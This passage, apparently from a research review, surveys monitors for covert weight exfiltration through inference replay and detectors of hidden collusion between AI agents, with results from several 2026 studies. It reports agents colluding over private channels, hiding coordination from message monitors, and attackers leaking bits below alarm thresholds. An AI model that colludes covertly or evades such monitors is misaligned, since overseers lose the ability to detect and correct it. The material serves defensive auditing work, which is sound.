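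The verifier replays each answer with the original seed and notes where the tokens differ. Because between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one difference, depending on the model, it also measures the gap between the two leading tokens' total scores. Where this gap was narrowest, roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens differed on replay, compared with less than 0.1% where it was widest.

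To calibrate the monitor, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 honest answers to choose seven minimum gaps, starting at zero. They used another 125 to estimate, for each minimum, how often an honest answer contains a mismatch with a gap at least that large. A small sample can make this rate look too low by chance, so they used a cautious upper estimate, q.

The evidence for each gap starts at 1. After every answer, the monitor multiplies it by

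E = 1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not. The number λ determines how strongly the monitor reacts, and the monitor sets it using only earlier answers.

Suppose q is 0.2 and λ is 2. A mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.6, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.6. If mismatches occur in 20% of answers, the average factor is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If a leak raises that rate to 50%, the evidence typically reaches 200 after about 24 answers.

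The monitor raises an alarm when the average evidence for the seven gaps reaches 200. On honest traffic, the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays a game that is fair or unfavorable to the gambler. The chance of ever reaching 200 coins is at most 1 in 200, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 0.5%. Another 0.5% covers the chance that calibration set one of the rates too low, so the overall limit is 1%.

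Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against an attacker who did not know the seed and one who did. They ran 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. The last two columns of the table show the highest leak rate they tested for the attacker who knew the seed.

| Model | Median answers before alarm, seed unknown | Bits per token, seed known | Streams caught, seed known |
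|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

In every stream, the monitor caught the attacker who lacked the seed. Given the estimated leak rates and average answer lengths, that attacker could have leaked roughly 130 to 740 bits before a typical alarm. This is a negligible fraction of a model, but for three of the four models it is more than a 256-bit key.

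The attacker with the seed was much harder to catch on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B, the two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Their honest answers had more mismatches between tokens with widely separated scores, so a leak stood out less. Small numerical differences may change which part of the network a token uses, but four models are too few to establish this as the cause.

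No honest stream triggered an alarm. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token labelled "dangerous" by the method of Rinberg and colleagues. This rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of honest streams and never caught the attacker without the seed. The earlier work had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this is a failure of the added rule. The false alarms are unsurprising, because even if only 0.01% of honest tokens were labelled dangerous, the 250 honest answers from Qwen3-30B, about 70,000 tokens in total, would contain seven on average.

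The 1% limit depends on later traffic resembling the calibration data. A change in customers' prompts, the model, the hardware or the software may require a new calibration, and the provider has to be sure that the server is honest during calibration. The experiment also processed one request at a time, while a busy service handles many together, which is a major source of rounding differences. Every simulated leak began with the first answer, so the results do not show how quickly the monitor would catch a server compromised after months of honest service.

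### Detecting collusion between agents

Replaying an agent's messages does not expose collusion, so detectors have to look for patterns in what agents write and do, or inspect the models' internal calculations.

*Steganalysis* is the detection of hidden messages without necessarily reading them. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, from August 2026, applies it to agents that belong to different organisations, none of which can inspect the others' models. The proposed detector combines five kinds of evidence:

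- whether agents' outputs predict outcomes that they should not affect, such as who wins an auction;
- whether the results would look different if the agents swapped identities;
- unusual wording;
- unusual timing;
- unusual use of tools.

The detector would set its alarm threshold using groups known to be honest, for a false-alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%. The planned tests include agents that change their signalling after each round to evade detection, and the final tests exclude schemes used for training. However, the paper's detection rates are only placeholders for possible results, so it is still unknown how well the detector works on familiar or unfamiliar schemes.

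The paper does derive a limit that applies to any detector with the same information. If the detector flags a share α of honest groups, the share of colluding groups it can catch is at most

α + √(ε/2),

where ε is the divergence between honest and colluding behaviour over everything the detector sees, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With ε at 0.005, even the best detector can catch only five percentage points more colluding groups than honest ones. If it sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, and each message adds evidence independently, that margin falls by half.

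The paper uses this to predict a covert rate below which detection is no better than chance, and suggests that auditors treat it as an upper limit on what could have passed unnoticed. It mistakenly says that extra tools lower this threshold because they give agents more places to hide signals. By the paper's own definition, they would raise it. By the square-root law, the threshold should fall as the detector observes more rounds, unless the agents can imitate honest behaviour exactly. A certificate would therefore have to specify how many rounds the auditor observed.

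*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents write with what they do. The agents cooperate on tasks, such as scheduling hospital patients, for which the researchers can calculate each agent's "regret", the number of points it loses by not making its best choice given what the others did. The "coalition advantage" is the other agents' average regret minus the suspected colluders' average regret. If the suspects lose two points each and the others lose five each, the advantage is three. Separately, a language model scores the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for collusion.

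In the main experiment, two agents got a private channel but no instruction to collude. Their advantage rose with 11 of the 19 models tested, while the message score rose by at least one point with only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, both counts were 15. The 11 models are weak evidence on their own, because chance would produce at least that many about a third of the time if the channel had no effect. But the gap between the two measures is a good reason not to rely on messages alone. Some agents also wrote plans to collude and then acted normally.

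*Colosseum* does not need to recognise a particular code, so it should help detect unfamiliar schemes if they affect the results of the task. But the auditor has to know which agents to suspect and what a good result looks like. The main results compare averages without an alarm threshold, so they include no detection or false-alarm rates. Nakamura and colleagues also found that colluding was more effective when the group included the agent that controlled shared supplies, which suggests that an auditor with limited time should check that agent first.

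### Looking inside the agents

A company that runs all the agents can also use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal calculations. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then tested the probes on a scheme they had not encountered, a blackjack game with hidden signals.

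The results use AUROC, the chance that a random colluding group scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On blackjack, the best way of combining the agents' scores reached 0.99 to 1.00 on all four models tested. A Claude Sonnet monitor that read the messages and was given examples from the committee task caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

However, no way of combining scores was best on every task, so an auditor could not be sure of choosing the right one in advance. The probes also worked less well when agents colluded without being told to. In one such setting, agents put their coordination into words in only two of 229 colluding episodes.

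Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a more basic problem with earlier tests. Every colluding agent had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. They added agents that were instructed to collude but refused.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Earlier probe, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| New probe trained with refusers, same comparison | 1.00 |
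| Same new probe, instructions removed | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices, instructions removed | 0.73 |
| Probes on agents trained to have a collusive goal, no instructions | 0.995 |

The earlier probe did no better than guessing. When Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt *AcMAS*, a second published detector, it flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers. Their own probe seemed perfect until they removed the instructions. The last two rows are more encouraging because they suggest that a model's internal state contains some trace of its decision or goal, though the probe in the last row may have detected another effect of the extra training.

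At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts to collude. Its usefulness depends on how common collusion is. If one group in 1,000 colludes, among 100,000 groups the probe would catch 45 of the 100 colluding ones and wrongly flag 999 honest ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. The probe could help investigators decide where to look, but an alarm alone would not be enough to accuse anyone.

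Reading the agents' messages detected even fewer attempts. The best monitor of their public positions caught only 5% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate, and in 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's goal before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman also found that calibration did not keep false alarms within the promised rate when prompts were worded differently, so auditors would have to recalibrate for new kinds of work.

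### What a ceiling is worth

One view is that undetectable channels make an audit meaningless. If colluding agents can produce exactly the messages that honest agents would, a clean result is equally likely whether or not the agents are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman accept that agents can, in principle, always fool a monitor that reads only the conversation. A certificate could also do harm if it persuaded a company to give its agents too much freedom.

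Rinberg and colleagues defend a more modest audit, in which the auditor has to prove only that anyone who avoids detection must steal weights slowly, not that nobody is stealing them. Any detection scheme forces a thief to choose between a fast theft that someone will probably notice and a slow one that stays hidden. The Orange Book's guideline was a similar compromise, since it called for the ability to audit channels above 0.1 bits per second but not slower ones.

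Certifying a ceiling on covert channel capacity is convincing for model weights, because a thief needs nearly all of them and a low enough ceiling keeps the theft unfinished for years. It is much less reassuring for a single agreed signal or a patient's diagnosis, which takes very little data to leak. A ceiling can be useful against collusion between agents if the design makes it very low, for example by limiting each message to one of a few fixed forms. But if agents exchange ordinary prose, the auditor can certify little more than that the tests found no collusion of the kinds they could detect.

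The certificate should give the ceiling in bits per day, because a limit per token means little without the volume of traffic. It should also specify the period and the channels it covers.

### Independent checks of published limits

Published figures can change a lot when other researchers test them. In adversarial tests, Kezins found that verification caused about half the slowdown Rinberg and colleagues had reported, or less. The collusion probes fared even worse when Mohsin and Rahman added agents that refused to collude. Neither result makes the defence useless, but both are good reasons for an auditor to repeat the measurements instead of copying the developer's figures into a certificate.

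Limits for one service may also be wrong for another. Anthropic employee Keri Warr co-authored the verification study by Rinberg and colleagues and the monitoring study by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, but the limits in both come from open-weight models, not Claude. Somebody seems to have tried the verification scheme in practice, since the study's acknowledgements thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing it in real-world settings. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat rounding noise as a property of the model together with its serving system, and recommend calibrating each deployment separately. An auditor could not use their Qwen results to certify Claude, or even Qwen on another company's servers.

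Anthropic's public descriptions of its egress limits leave out the capped rate, perhaps to avoid telling thieves how slowly they would have to send the weights out. The company could give an independent assessor the rate, the size of the weights and a list of all the links that carry data out, and let the assessor try to exceed the cap. The assessor could then publish only the minimum time a theft through those links would take.
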